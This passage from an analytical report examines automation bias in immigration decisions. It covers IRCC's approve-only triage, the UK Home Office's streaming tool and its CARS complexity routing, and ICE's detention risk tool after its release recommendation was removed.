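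| Share of all files approved automatically | Ineligible share of the manual queue | Likelihood ratio | A 60% estimate falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 1.14 | 57% |
| 34% (the pilot) | 30% | 1.73 | 46% |
| 60% | 49% | 3.9 | 28% |
| 75% | 79% | 14.6 | 9% |

A tool for low-risk travellers might approve 95% of applications, with 99.9% of those approvals correct, in a population where 98% are eligible. The European Union's travel authorisation for visa-exempt visitors is likely to be closer to this case than to the Canadian one. Out of every 100,000 applications, 5,000 would go to officers, and 1,905 of those (38%) would be ineligible, compared with 2% of all applicants. The likelihood ratio is about 30, meaning that ineligible applicants are about 30 times as likely as eligible ones to miss automatic approval. Although 62% of the people in the manual queue are eligible, an officer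 who counted the non-approval twice would cut a 60% estimate of eligibility to about 5%. An applicant would have to look almost 97% likely to be eligible before the second count to remain more likely eligible than not after it.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, observed this concentration in systems that handle some cases themselves and pass the rest to a person. They tested three methods on chest X-rays, with a rare class that made up about 3% of the training images. When the systems handled 90% of the images, they passed on only about 10% of images overall but between 38% and 48% of the rare class. The rare class became more over-represented among the images passed on as the systems handled a larger share. These systems could also decide rare cases themselves, whereas an approve-only tool must send every application it doesn't approve to an officer, so the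 concentration would probably be stronger.

An authority that improves its tool therefore also changes the mix of applications left for officers to decide. An application that would have been ordinary in the queue before the improvement may now be among many weak ones, read by an officer who has become used to refusing, even though it is just as good as it was.

### What training can truthfully say

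Applications in the queue of those the tool did not approve are refused more often than applications in general. If a trainer tells officers that a missing approval means nothing, officers who work in that queue will notice the higher rate of refusals and may then trust the rest of the training less. Once an officer has read a file in full and weighed it properly, though, the missing approval adds no information about that file, as long as the tool had no facts that she lacks.

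IRCC's warning to its officers is correct, but it doesn't mention double counting. A fuller instruction would add that files without an automatic approval are weaker on average, but that whatever makes a particular file weak is already in the file. Officers should count that weakness once, and not again because the approval is missing.

Even an accurate explanation may not be enough. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, showed them fifty examples of its output, and made them pass a comprehension test before they began. The radiologists still treated its estimates as independent of their own reading.

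*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a missing output. The researchers asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure, each of whom might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. For one group, the AI withheld its prediction on some of the possible conditions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". Before seeing this message, these clinicians had to acknowledge that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

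When the AI withheld its opinion, clinicians failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% on similar decisions made without AI. Unnecessary treatments hardly changed, at 41% and 40% of the cases where no treatment was needed. This pattern would make sense if clinicians took the missing opinion as a sign that the condition was absent, much as an officer might take a missing approval as a sign that an applicant is ineligible.

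Jabbour and colleagues offer another explanation, that the conditions the AI displayed came to mind more easily and crowded out the others. Every clinician also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the difference. The rise was about 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and only 2 among those who had, so experience with these tools may help. But the clinicians with that experience were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

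### A group's record and a person's file

Even a correct statistic may be the wrong kind of reason to refuse someone. The ineligible share of the manual queue is a base rate, which describes the group and takes no account of what is in a particular file. Lawyers and philosophers have long doubted that a base rate can justify a finding against an individual. *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* gives the standard comparison, in which an eyewitness makes it 80% probable that one defendant is guilty, while another defendant merely belongs to a population in which 80% committed the crime. Many theorists hold that a court may rely on the eyewitness but not on the population figure, although the probabilities are equal. *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* cites three American civil cases, decided between 1940 and 1969, in which courts appeared to agree, even though civil claims need less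 proof than criminal charges.

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, use Bayes' rule to explain the difference. If past offenders commit 80% of an area's burglaries but make up 1% of its population, a past conviction seems to multiply the odds of guilt by 80. But they argue that the 80% describes burglaries in general. The share of past offenders among people who would commit this particular burglary, in this place and by this method, is unknown and may be quite different. The conviction therefore supports the claim that a suspect commits burglaries at some time, but not that he committed this one.

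This argument protects a visa applicant less than a defendant. Di Bello and colleagues accept that profiles meet less resistance in bail decisions, where a judge predicts whether someone will offend at all. An officer who asks whether a visitor will go home on time is also making a prediction. But forging a bank letter is a single past act, and a group's record is a poor way to decide whether this visitor did it. For the prediction, the stronger objection to using a non-approval is the double count, which holds even if the law lets officers consider how similar applicants behaved.

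McEvenue and Mann explain that fairness in Canadian law requires that an applicant know the case she has to meet and have a chance to respond. They add that, under equality law, a government action is less likely to discriminate if it reflects a person's actual circumstances. She can answer a doubt about her savings with another bank statement, but she can do nothing about the eligibility of the other people in her queue.

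## British visitor visas: from risk colours to complexity labels

IRCC advises against labelling files green, yellow and red because officers may read the colours as instructions. From 2015, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a streaming tool that rated each visa application green, amber or red before an official decided it. In August 2020, facing a court case, the Home Office withdrew the tool and started sorting files by complexity.

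British government inspectors examined both the risk colours and the complexity labels that replaced them, but their reports allow only a limited before-and-after comparison. They published refusal rates for each colour in 2017, but none for the complexity labels in 2023.

### A colour for every file

*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes the streaming tool used at two of the sixteen offices that then decided British visas. David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, and his team carried out the inspection between November 2016 and March 2017. The tool was a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. The Home Office supplied it with data on known abuses, such as visitors who had broken the conditions of an earlier visa.

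Green meant low risk. Amber meant medium risk, with thin or evenly balanced evidence and "potential for refusal". Red meant high risk, and the Home Office defined red applications as appearing to have "a greater likelihood of refusal". The British definitions therefore included a forecast of refusal, which a Canadian officer can only infer from the lack of an automatic approval.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that the Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities, and that applicants with a listed nationality automatically got a red rating. Other nationalities could contribute to an amber or red rating when combined with other factors. British equality law normally forbids officials to treat people differently because of their nationality, but a minister can authorise them to examine applications from certain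 nationals more rigorously. The Home Office relied on such an authorisation, which did not allow officers to count nationality against an applicant when deciding the case.

### What the refusal rates can show

The table gives Croydon's daily targets at the time of the inspection, and its results for visitor visas in January and February 2017.

| Rating | Target per officer per day | Applications | Granted | Refused |
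|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% |

In a working day of about seven hours, an officer had roughly six minutes for a green file, 12 for an amber one and 17 for a red one. Istanbul had similar targets, plus a target of 100 a day for "super green" files, which officials one grade lower could decide. When applications there rose in autumn 2016, officers averaged 137 decisions a day, or just over three minutes each.

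Officers in Croydon were 14 times as likely to refuse a red file as a green one. The colours may have influenced their decisions, but a tool that sorted files accurately and influenced nobody would also produce a wide gap, because weak applications would collect under red. To detect automation bias, we would need to know what share of the same red files officers would have refused without seeing a colour. Bolt's figures are consistent with 51%, which would mean the colour had no effect, and with 46%, which would mean it added about 350 refusals in two months.

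Extra checks could also have widened the gap. Officers put amber and red files through what the Home Office calls enrichment, which can mean verifying documents, phoning an employer or interviewing a sponsor. These checks can uncover a forged bank statement that an officer with six minutes would miss. Some of the additional refusals would then be correct, and would come from closer checks on red files rather than deference to the colour.

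Some of Bolt's evidence counts against a strong effect. Officers granted about 3,120 red applications in the two months, so they were clearly willing to depart from the rating. Among applications for settlement, which means moving to Britain permanently, Croydon granted 72.2% of the red ones and 62.5% of the amber ones. Officers who followed the colours would have granted a higher share of the amber ones. But Bolt gives no totals for these applications, and the percentages could come from as few as 18 red and eight amber, so the difference may be due to chance.

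Managers told the inspectors that the colour rating was simply an indicator of risk, and staff described it as only a guide. But when the inspectors later disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them, treating a forecast as a reason for the decision.

Staff in Croydon described an occasion when one question was temporarily deleted from the tool by mistake, turning some normally green files amber. Those applicants were no weaker than the green applicants of the week before. The Home Office could have measured the effect of an amber rating by comparing the two groups' refusal rates, although the result would have combined the effect of the colour with that of the extra checks. Bolt records only that the mistake created additional work.

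### A manager's approval for the exceptions

An officer needed a manager's approval before granting a red application, but a red rating did not trigger this requirement for refusals. The Home Office aimed these reviews at decisions that "deviate from the norm", which also included refusals of green applications.

The Home Office treated granting a red application as a deviation, which made refusal the norm for red files. Officers had to discuss a decision to grant one, but not a decision to refuse. From such a rule, officers can learn that their department expects refusal, whatever they were taught about the colours and even if no manager tells them to refuse.

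The rule also made granting a red file more work. Besides finding a manager, the officer had to keep copies of the relevant documents, which she didn't have to do when granting a green file. Croydon's officers did their own photocopying, and their targets made no allowance for it. To refuse a file, the officer had to write a refusal notice and also keep documents. Bolt did not time the two routes, so it is unclear which was quicker.

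Croydon had five managers for eight posts. In January and February 2017 its officers made over 3,600 decisions that went against the colour rating, or about 18 per working day for each manager. Bolt doubted that managers could review so many properly, though in the files he sampled they had usually done the required reviews. Managers said they had no time for the random checks that might have caught mistakes in the remaining decisions.

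Even if officers had ignored the signal and the extra work, the rule would have pushed results towards refusal. Suppose they made the wrong decision in 5% of the red files they granted and 5% of those they refused. About 156 grants would be wrong, and a manager could stop each one. About 165 refusals would also be wrong, but nobody would have to look at them again, so the required reviews would correct only mistakes that favoured applicants.

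The inspectors sampled 99 refusals of general visitor visas during their site visits and disputed 16. The Home Office reversed six, stood by three and agreed to reassess the other seven. In another of Bolt's examples, an employer had promised to pay for a delivery driver living in Israel to take a five-day trip with his family. Officials contacted the employer, who confirmed everything, but the officer still refused the application for lack of evidence. By the time the Home Office reversed the refusal, the company's group had travelled without him. The disputed files indicate that officers overlooked good evidence, but Bolt does not give the files' colours, so they do not show that a red rating was the cause.

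Bolt was more concerned about the opposite mistake, an officer granting a green application without noticing its warning signs. He recommended that the Home Office change its reviews of granted green applications to take account of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already expects. He did not recommend the same change for refused red applications. He also thought referring higher-risk files to a manager was an effective safeguard against errors.

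A department that fears wrong grants more than wrong refusals has reason to review the grants first. It would still need to review a random sample of refusals among red-rated applications to find out how many good applicants it turns away because of the rule.

### The case that never reached judgment

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a British campaigning charity, applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. Foxglove, a legal non-profit, represented it. JCWI argued that the tool discriminated by nationality, in breach of the Equality Act 2010, and that its results were irrational. Foxglove added that the Home Office had not carried out the legally required data protection assessment.

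The discrimination claim relied heavily on automation bias. The minister had authorised closer examination of certain nationals, which gave the Home Office a defence as long as the tool only determined how closely officers examined applications. Foxglove replied that the ratings also influenced the decisions themselves. It argued that a red rating led officers to give more weight to evidence against an applicant than to evidence in her favour, and that the gap in success rates between red and green ratings proved this. The gap alone can't prove that, as the Croydon figures illustrate.

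Foxglove also relied on Bolt's report. In UK Human Rights Blog's account of the argument, Bolt had found that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool", but he wrote only that there was a risk of this. The blog also puts the success rate for green applications at about 99.5%, well above Bolt's 96.4% for Croydon. According to The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, Bolt also told a parliamentary group's inquiry that officials who relied too much on the tool might base decisions on generalised indicators instead of the merits of the case.

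The claim of irrationality concerned a feedback loop. The Home Office could list a nationality if it was associated with many "adverse events". These included overstaying and unauthorised work, but also refused visa applications. The loop ran as follows:

1. The Home Office lists a nationality, and its applicants get red ratings.
2. Officers refuse red applications more often than others.
3. The Home Office counts those refusals as adverse events.
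4. The higher count keeps the nationality on the list, so its next applicants get red ratings too.

The loop distorts the list only if a red rating itself raises the refusal rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Home Office lists every nationality with a refusal rate above 20%, and that officers would refuse 17% of applicants from each of two countries on the merits. The first country gets onto the list after an unusually bad year. If a red rating adds five percentage points, that country's refusal rate settles at 22% and it stays on the list, while the second country stays off it at 17%. If a red rating adds nothing, the first country's rate falls back to 17% and it comes off the list.

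Both of JCWI's main arguments therefore needed evidence that a red rating changed what happened to an application. For the feedback loop, that change did not have to come from bias. Closer checks on red-rated applications would have the same effect if they uncovered problems that officers missed in other files.

The feedback loop needed only a fixed set of questions and a list that officials updated from their own refusals. It did not need machine learning, although UK Human Rights Blog likens the tool to reinforcement learning, which is a type of machine learning. *Visas* (Malhotra, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, denies that the tool used artificial intelligence.

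On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote to Foxglove that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned how applications "are allocated for decision making". They thus described the tool as a way of distributing work, and they denied that it discriminated. EPIC's *UK Government Agrees to Stop Using ‘Visa Streaming’ Algorithm* reports that the home secretary, Priti Patel, committed to considering unconscious bias and the use of nationality in the redesign.

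The Home Office withdrew the tool before any court could review it, so no judge decided whether the colours had influenced officers, or whether the minister's authorisation covered the way the Home Office used them. JCWI said the Home Office's decision "effectively concedes the claim". The news site DIGIT nevertheless described the case as the first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision in the UK.

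### Complexity in place of risk

The Home Office had a replacement within days. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, recounts how staff began checking each application by hand for four favourable facts. David Neal was Bolt's successor as chief inspector. The four facts were:

- The applicant had travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in one of the countries of the European Economic Area or the Schengen border-free zone, in the past five years.
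- The trip would cost the applicant no more than 10% of her annual income.
- The applicant or her financial sponsor had been in work for the past two years.
- The applicant planned to stay for less than a month.

An application with at least three of these was "non-complex" and went to an administrative officer, the junior grade. Any other application was "complex" and went to an executive officer, one grade higher.

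Suppose the woman travelling with her son were visiting a sister in Manchester instead of Canada. She has never been to Europe, but she has a steady job and plans to stay three weeks. Her file is non-complex if the trip costs 9% of her income but complex if it costs 11%, though the difference hardly makes her a less genuine visitor. Her son would not count against her as he did in Canada, because under the Home Office's later guidance a child in a family group takes the label of the parent or lead applicant.

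In October 2021, the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities for closer examination under a new ministerial authorisation. Kapadia, writing for the law firm ARK Law five years after the tool was withdrawn, says the government promised that replacement systems would not use nationality. But the government's letter, as UK Human Rights Blog quotes it, excluded nationality only during the redesign.

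In November 2021 the Home Office automated much of the sorting and named the system the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). CARS first compares an application with risk profiles, which are combinations of facts that officials have linked to past abuse. The Home Office's example is a first-time traveller of a listed nationality who lives in her own country and works for an employer whose staff have submitted forged bank statements.

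Neal's inspectors examined 41 profiles that sent applications to executive officers, covering 21 nationalities. None used nationality alone, although the Home Office did treat four low-risk nationalities as non-complex on that basis. Some were still very broad. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain visa centre, because around 6% of such applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. An officer who counted a match against an applicant would be penalising everyone in the group for something that about 94% of them had not done.

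The Home Office weakened the feedback loop but did not remove it. By the time of Neal's inspection, it added a nationality to the list because of the number of asylum claims or the rate of refusals under two rules about false information and deception. An ordinary refusal for weak finances no longer counted. But if officials check applicants of listed nationalities more closely, they will find more of the forged documents those applicants submit, and the resulting refusals will help to keep those nationalities on the list.

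### What the labels mean

Since April 2023 the system has used four labels. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023), its guidance for staff, defines them as follows:

| Label | Reason for it | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Non-complex, direct routing | One strong favourable fact, such as a record of compliant travel | Either grade |
| Non-complex, multiple attributes | At least three of nine weaker favourable facts, including one that officials can verify objectively | Either grade |
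| Complex, multiple attributes | Too few favourable facts for the system to judge the file's complexity | Executive officer |
| Complex, direct routing | A match with a risk profile or known fraud data, or another strong sign of complexity, such as a declared criminal record | Executive officer |

A file can therefore be complex because its phone number appeared in earlier fraudulent applications, or because the applicant has few favourable facts. The officer may learn something from a fraud match that she could not have learned by reading the file, whereas she will already know about a shortage of favourable facts once she has read it. The Home Office explains this difference in its guidance and gives executive officers access to the risk profiles so that they can understand why a file matched. This is a fuller explanation than the warning in IRCC's public notes.

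Under the guidance, officers also "must not use the complexity routing as a basis for their assessment", and sending a file to an executive officer must create "no presumption" about the result. This goes further than IRCC's instruction, since officers may not treat the label as even one factor against the applicant.

But the Home Office also lets the labels affect how officers work. Officers don't always have to verify every statement in a non-complex application, while a match with a risk profile leads to more rigorous scrutiny. The department can ask officers not to treat a label as evidence, but it can't keep labels from influencing the results if officers examine some files more closely because of them.

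The software still uses some of the old vocabulary. To record a complexity label, staff use a function called "Change risk rating" and enter "outcome of streaming tool" as the reason.

### Junior officers who can only approve

Junior officers may grant visas but not refuse them. If they doubt an application, they must relabel it "re-routed as complex" and pass it to an executive officer. Their role is much like that of IRCC's approve-only tool.

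Of the 6,280 applications in Neal's figures for 1 November 2022, junior officers re-routed 529, about 15% of those that had started as non-complex. An executive officer could take a re-routed file as a stronger hint to refuse than a Canadian non-approval, because a colleague has read it and chosen not to approve it. The permitted reasons for re-routing range from mild ones, such as missing information, to serious ones, such as irregularities in the evidence.

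The junior officer must write a full note of her reasons, so the executive officer can tell which kind of file it is. An explanation like this would have helped the woman travelling with her son in Canada. The note could also draw the executive officer's attention to the junior officer's doubt and away from the rest of the file. Neal did not compare decisions on re-routed applications with decisions on similar ones that went straight to executive officers.

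The daily targets discouraged re-routing. Junior officers told the inspectors that they were expected to handle 40 to 50 applications a day, and that re-routed files did not count. A doubtful file therefore counted towards a junior officer's target only if she approved it. The target for executive officers was 25.

### What inspectors found in 2022 and 2023

Neal's team did its inspection in December 2022 and January 2023, before the system had four labels. They visited Croydon and Liverpool, watched officers decide applications and sampled 100 files from around the world. They judged that the system had routed 99 of the files correctly, but that staff should then have re-routed three of them.

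Officers of both grades understood confirmation bias and knew they should not make assumptions based on the label. Executive officers said they did not look at the system's result because they were assessing the applicant's credibility. The inspectors watched them work and saw no sign that they considered it, but officers under observation may be unusually careful. People can also misjudge their own behaviour, as the pilots in the engine-fire simulation did. Even if executive officers never open the routing note, they know that most of their files reached them because the system or a colleague classed them as complex.

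In 81 of the 100 files, the inspectors were completely satisfied that there was no evidence of the routing influencing the decision. In the other 19, officers had written that they had taken account of the routing. Staff said this was a standard line, and the Home Office said the files needed a record that an officer of the correct grade had decided the case. Neither number measures bias, because an officer who relied on a label could write a refusal that discussed only bank statements, and the standard line may appear in files where the label was ignored.

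Managers disagreed about how much officers should know. Some wanted caseworkers to see the information behind the routing, because an officer unaware of a known risk may make the wrong decision. Another manager said that under the previous system "red was refuse and green was issue", and that routing now "doesn't influence the decision as much as it used to". This is one person's impression, but it contrasts with what the Home Office told Foxglove's lawyers in 2020, which was that the old tool was part of how it allocated work.

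A local shortcut created the clearest push towards refusal. Under the Home Office's policy, applications that matched certain risk profiles went to a specialist team, which considered whether to run extra checks before an officer made the decision. For one nationality this created too much work, so managers sent the files straight to officers. An officer could then refuse an application without the checks, but had to send it to the specialist team before granting it. A senior manager had approved the arrangement.

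This meant that, as under the old rule about red files, granting a visa took an extra step that refusing one did not, although the label no longer mentioned risk. It also meant that an applicant could be refused before anyone made the checks that might have cleared them.

Staff had created other risk signals of their own, and they still sorted applicants by risk after the official labels were replaced. At one office, they had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors could find no clear legal basis for this. Staff at one office also ignored the non-complex label on files from certain visa centres and sent them to executive officers. Some junior officers had learned the indicators in the risk profiles and re-routed a file if it matched about three of them.

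In one week, closer checks in Croydon found between 80 and 100 forgeries in applications that the system had sent to the specialist team, a marked increase on the period before CARS. If complex applications turn out to have a higher refusal rate, some of the difference will come from forged documents rather than from how officers read the label.

### What the Home Office checked

Complex applications took longer. Of the applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, about 48% of complex ones and 66% of re-routed ones took more than 15 working days, compared with about 7% of non-complex ones. Neal gives no comparable figures for grants and refusals, so his report does not show whether officers were more likely to refuse complex applications, let alone whether the label caused any difference.

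Managers were supposed to review 10% of both complex and non-complex decisions. Unlike the 2017 reviews, this requirement covered ordinary decisions as well as surprising ones. In the inspectors' sample, a manager or colleague had reviewed 16 of the 100 files, and the inspectors doubted the quality of two of those reviews. Managers reviewed less when they had many new staff, and junior officers rarely learned what happened to the files they re-routed. Neal found little evidence of sufficient checks on CARS.

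The Home Office learned more from the visas it granted than from those it refused. Specialist teams studied cases in which visitors had claimed asylum, broken their visa conditions or otherwise caused concern after getting a visa. The 2023 guidance added a monthly check on at least 10% of visa recipients to see whether they had complied. As in Canada, such checks cannot detect refusals that were too harsh.

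In its response, the Home Office (2023) accepted all five of Neal's recommendations and reported that it had already carried out four. It said it had reviewed the risk profiles, found no reason to change any, and updated their review dates. It had also reminded staff to follow only published guidance, which should have ended the shortcut for refusals, and issued new rules for reviewing decisions. The response is the department's own account and includes no measurement of how officers' decisions changed.

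### New decisions or only new words?

| | Streaming tool in Croydon, 2017 | CARS at the 2022–23 inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Risk: green, amber or red | Complexity: non-complex or complex |
| Daily target | 75 green, 35 amber, 25 red | 40 to 50 non-complex, 25 complex |
| Listed nationality | Automatically red | Complex if other facts also match a risk profile |
| Routine reviews | Mainly decisions that departed from the colour | 10% of decisions under each label |
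| Refusal rates by label | In Bolt's report | Not in Neal's report |

The new review rule was probably the change that protected applicants most. A label alone no longer meant that an officer needed a manager's permission to grant a visa, so the rule no longer implied that refusal was the expected answer. The shortcut that Neal found shows how easily local managers could bring that implication back.

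The effect of the wording is harder to judge. An officer who reads "complex" may think less about refusal than one who reads "red", but the Home Office changed the officers' grades, the sorting criteria and the reviews along with the words. The pandemic also cut applications sharply in 2020. Even if the Home Office published refusal rates for both systems, a fall in refusals would not show which of these changes caused it.

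A better test would use the cut-off between labels. Under the 2020 rules, applicants with two favourable facts were labelled complex and those with three non-complex, so the Home Office could look for a jump in refusals at that point. The jump would partly reflect the different grades of officer who usually decide each group. However, executive officers also decide non-complex applications when there are too few junior officers, and comparing only their decisions would remove much of that effect. The most direct test would be to hide the label from some executive officers at random, since they say they don't use it.

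### What is in use in 2026

The Home Office made CARS permanent in 2023 and renamed the visitor version CARS(V). In October 2024 Malhotra confirmed that CARS(V) was the current system for visitor visas and said it does not use artificial intelligence.

The Home Office has since extended the same approach, first to student visas in August 2023 (*Complexity application routing solution*, 2023). In April 2025 it extended the approach to marriage and family visas (*Complexity application routing solution (family migration) (CARS(FM)) (accessible)*, 2025) and to the relatives of refugees (*Complexity application routing solution*, 2025).

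The Home Office probably still uses CARS(V) for visitor visas. A minister's answer from 2024 cannot confirm what officers use in 2026, but the department was still extending this way of sorting files in 2025. It has also adopted tools that, unlike CARS(V), use artificial intelligence. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, describes several of them, including one that helps to prioritise immigration cases.

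## Two enforcement tools: a missing release option and unequal effort to disagree

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used an automated tool since 2012 to advise its officers whether to detain someone. In 2017 ICE removed "release" from the advice the tool could give. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend enforcement action against migrants. Officials must write an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it.

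ICE's tool and IPIC can both recommend action against a person, which IRCC's tools never do, so officials who follow them are taking actual advice rather than inferring it from a missing approval. They are still relevant because ICE's records show what officials decided before and after a favourable output disappeared, and IPIC makes one answer more work than the other.

### How ICE's tool reached a recommendation

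ICE introduced its Risk Classification Assessment to limit detention to people who might abscond or endanger others. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, a 2020 report by Koulish and Evans, describes the four parts of the assessment:

1. An officer records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy, serious illness or sole responsibility for a child.
2. The tool checks whether the law requires detention, for example because of certain criminal offences.
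3. It scores the danger to the public, mainly from criminal records.
4. It scores the risk of flight, at first from facts such as family ties, length of residence and a stable address.

The tool converts each of the two scores into a low, medium or high rating, and the combination determines the output. It originally had four outputs: detain without bond, detain but offer bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. A bond is money that a person loses if she fails to appear for her hearing. The officer then had to record whether he agreed and give reasons for any disagreement, and a supervisor made the final decision.

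ICE could change the scores and the outputs without a change in the law. In February 2015, under President Obama, it stopped the tool from recommending bond and made the date of entry the main factor in flight risk. The tool then recommended release only for people with a low rating on both scores. After 5 June 2017, under President Trump, it did not recommend release for anyone.

Reuters revealed the second change in June 2018. In a statement quoted in Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, confirmed the change and said its purpose was to align ICE's processes with an executive order on immigration enforcement. ICE told reporters that staff could still override the tool, according to The Daily Dot, and that the tool could still make recommendations about bond, according to Vice's *ICE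 modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*. New York's records contain no bond recommendation after February 2015.

Reuters also reported that ICE detained more than 43,000 people without a criminal history in 2017, three times as many as the year before. That figure doesn't show how often ICE released people, because it also rises when ICE arrests more of them.

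### Release in New York, 2013 to 2019

The *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), a political scientist's evidence in a lawsuit against ICE, does give release rates. It covers 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York office. The table combines its yearly figures for everyone with those for the lowest-risk group, the people the tool rated low risk for both danger and flight.

| Year | Everyone: detained without bond | Number in lowest-risk group | Tool recommended release | Tool left it to a supervisor | Released or offered bond |
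|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60% | 151 | 37% | 0% | 56% |
| 2014 | 60% | 331 | 71% | Under 1% | 65% |
| 2015 | 92% | 124 | 64% | 1% | 24% |
| 2016 | 94% | 113 | 73% | 0% | 42% |
| 2017 | 97% | 244 | 61% | 30% | 15% |
| 2018 | 99% | 163 | 0% | 88% | 3% |
| 2019 (to September) | 98% | 70 | 0% | 89% | 4% |

Before 6 June 2017 the New York office released about 16% of people and offered bond to another 13%. Afterwards it released under 2% and offered bond to almost nobody. This comparison overstates the 2017 change, because detention without bond had already risen from 60% to 92% in 2015. The 2017 change affected the lowest-risk group most, because it was the only group for which the tool still recommended release.

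The tool stopped recommending bond in 2015, but the figures do not show whether this caused officials to stop offering it. The office offered bond to 559 people in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016, although the law still allowed it. Bond also disappeared for the lowest-risk group, falling from 36 people in 2014 to one in 2015 and none in 2016, even though the tool had never recommended it for them. Either officials stopped considering bond for anyone once it no longer appeared on other files, or ICE had decided against bond and changed the software as part of that decision. The figures fit both explanations. ICE also changed its scoring in 2015, so the lowest-risk groups of 2014 and 2016 were made up of different kinds of people.

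### Separating the software from the policy

In 2017 the policy changed before the software did. In January President Trump signed an order directing agencies to enforce immigration law against everyone who could be deported. In February ICE told its staff to grant release "sparingly", according to the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020), a filing by the lawyers who sued ICE.

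Officials in New York began overriding the tool more often before anyone altered it. Koulish and Evans found that, among people the tool rated a low risk to the public, supervisors overrode its recommendation in about 15% of cases in February 2017 and almost 40% in May. Figures in Hausman's declaration also suggest an increase. In 2017 the tool recommended release for 148 people in the lowest-risk group, all before 6 June. Only 36 people in that group obtained release or bond in the whole year, so officials must have detained at least 112 of the 148, or 76%. The same subtraction for 2016 gives a minimum of 35 out of 82, or 43%.

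Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that removing release recommendations from the software lowered the chance of release, including release on bond, from around 10% to around 5%. This effect wasn't guaranteed, because officials might already have been ignoring most of those recommendations. Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after the change, a method called regression discontinuity in time. The January order and the February instructions applied throughout that period, so they can't easily explain a sudden drop in June.

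This is good evidence that the June change caused more detention, but ICE changed several things at once:

- It removed the release recommendation.
- It made the tool refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often, so that it recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.
- It raised some people's flight-risk scores. Belsher and colleagues explain that someone who had entered the country unlawfully before 2014 used to score 0 points for this, but after the change appears to have scored 14. A total of 10 was enough for a high-risk rating.
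- It emailed its field offices to announce the new version and explained that all the tool's recommendations would now comply with the president's orders.

Hausman acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. An officer who detained more people in late June may also have been responding to the email, which showed what headquarters wanted, rather than to the screen. The email and the new screen arrived at almost the same time, so comparing decisions before and after that date can't separate their effects. The halving therefore reflects all the changes together, not just the missing output.

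### Overrides in one direction

Before the change, ICE officers overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. This looks more like selective adherence, following automated advice mainly when it fits what one already believes, than too much trust in the tool, which would have led officers to follow both kinds of advice.

Hausman suggests another reason: ICE officers answer to their supervisors and lack a judge's independence. He contrasts them with judges who used similar tools to decide bail in criminal cases. In one study, judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations, almost the reverse of ICE's pattern. After June 2017, ICE officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain. When they ordered release, supervisors overruled them more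 often than before.

ICE judged the tool partly by how often officers overrode it, which created a perverse incentive to make the tool agree with them. *Punishing with Impunity*, a 2021 article by Koulish and Evans, argues that ICE repeatedly changed the scoring to reduce disagreement, and that this brought the tool closer to the preferences of officers who favoured detention. In New York the override rate dropped quickly once the tool stopped recommending release, because officials no longer had to disagree with it to detain a low-risk person, not because they had come to trust better advice.

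### When the tool made no recommendation

In ICE's records, the output closest to a non-approval is "supervisor to determine", which contains no advice. In 2018 the New York tool gave this output for 144 of the 163 people in the lowest-risk group and recommended detention for the other 19. Officials detained 158 of the 163 without bond, so they must have detained at least 139 of the 144 people (97%) for whom the tool had made no recommendation.

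By 2018 the tool could recommend only detention. When it made no recommendation, a supervisor looking for a hint should have found a mild one in favour of release, since the tool had not advised detaining that person. With an approve-only tool, the lack of a recommendation would instead hint at refusal. Supervisors still detained nearly everyone, which suggests that they were following ICE's policy rather than inferring advice to detain from the tool's output.

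In national records from 2012 to 2016, the tool also made no recommendation for most people with a special vulnerability, whom ICE had promised not to detain unless the law required it. The tool recommended release if both of their scores were low and otherwise usually left the decision to a supervisor. Koulish and Evans report that, of 21,674 vulnerable people not subject to mandatory detention, ICE detained 57% despite its promise, some with an offer of bond, and released 43%. That release rate was far higher than for New York's lowest-risk group in 2018.

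The two groups differ in place, period and personal circumstances, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the idea that officials interpret a missing recommendation according to what they think their managers want. If so, how a Canadian officer interprets a non-approval may depend less on the tool than on whether her managers treat the manual queue as ordinary work or as suspect files. IRCC could change how managers treat the queue without modifying the software.

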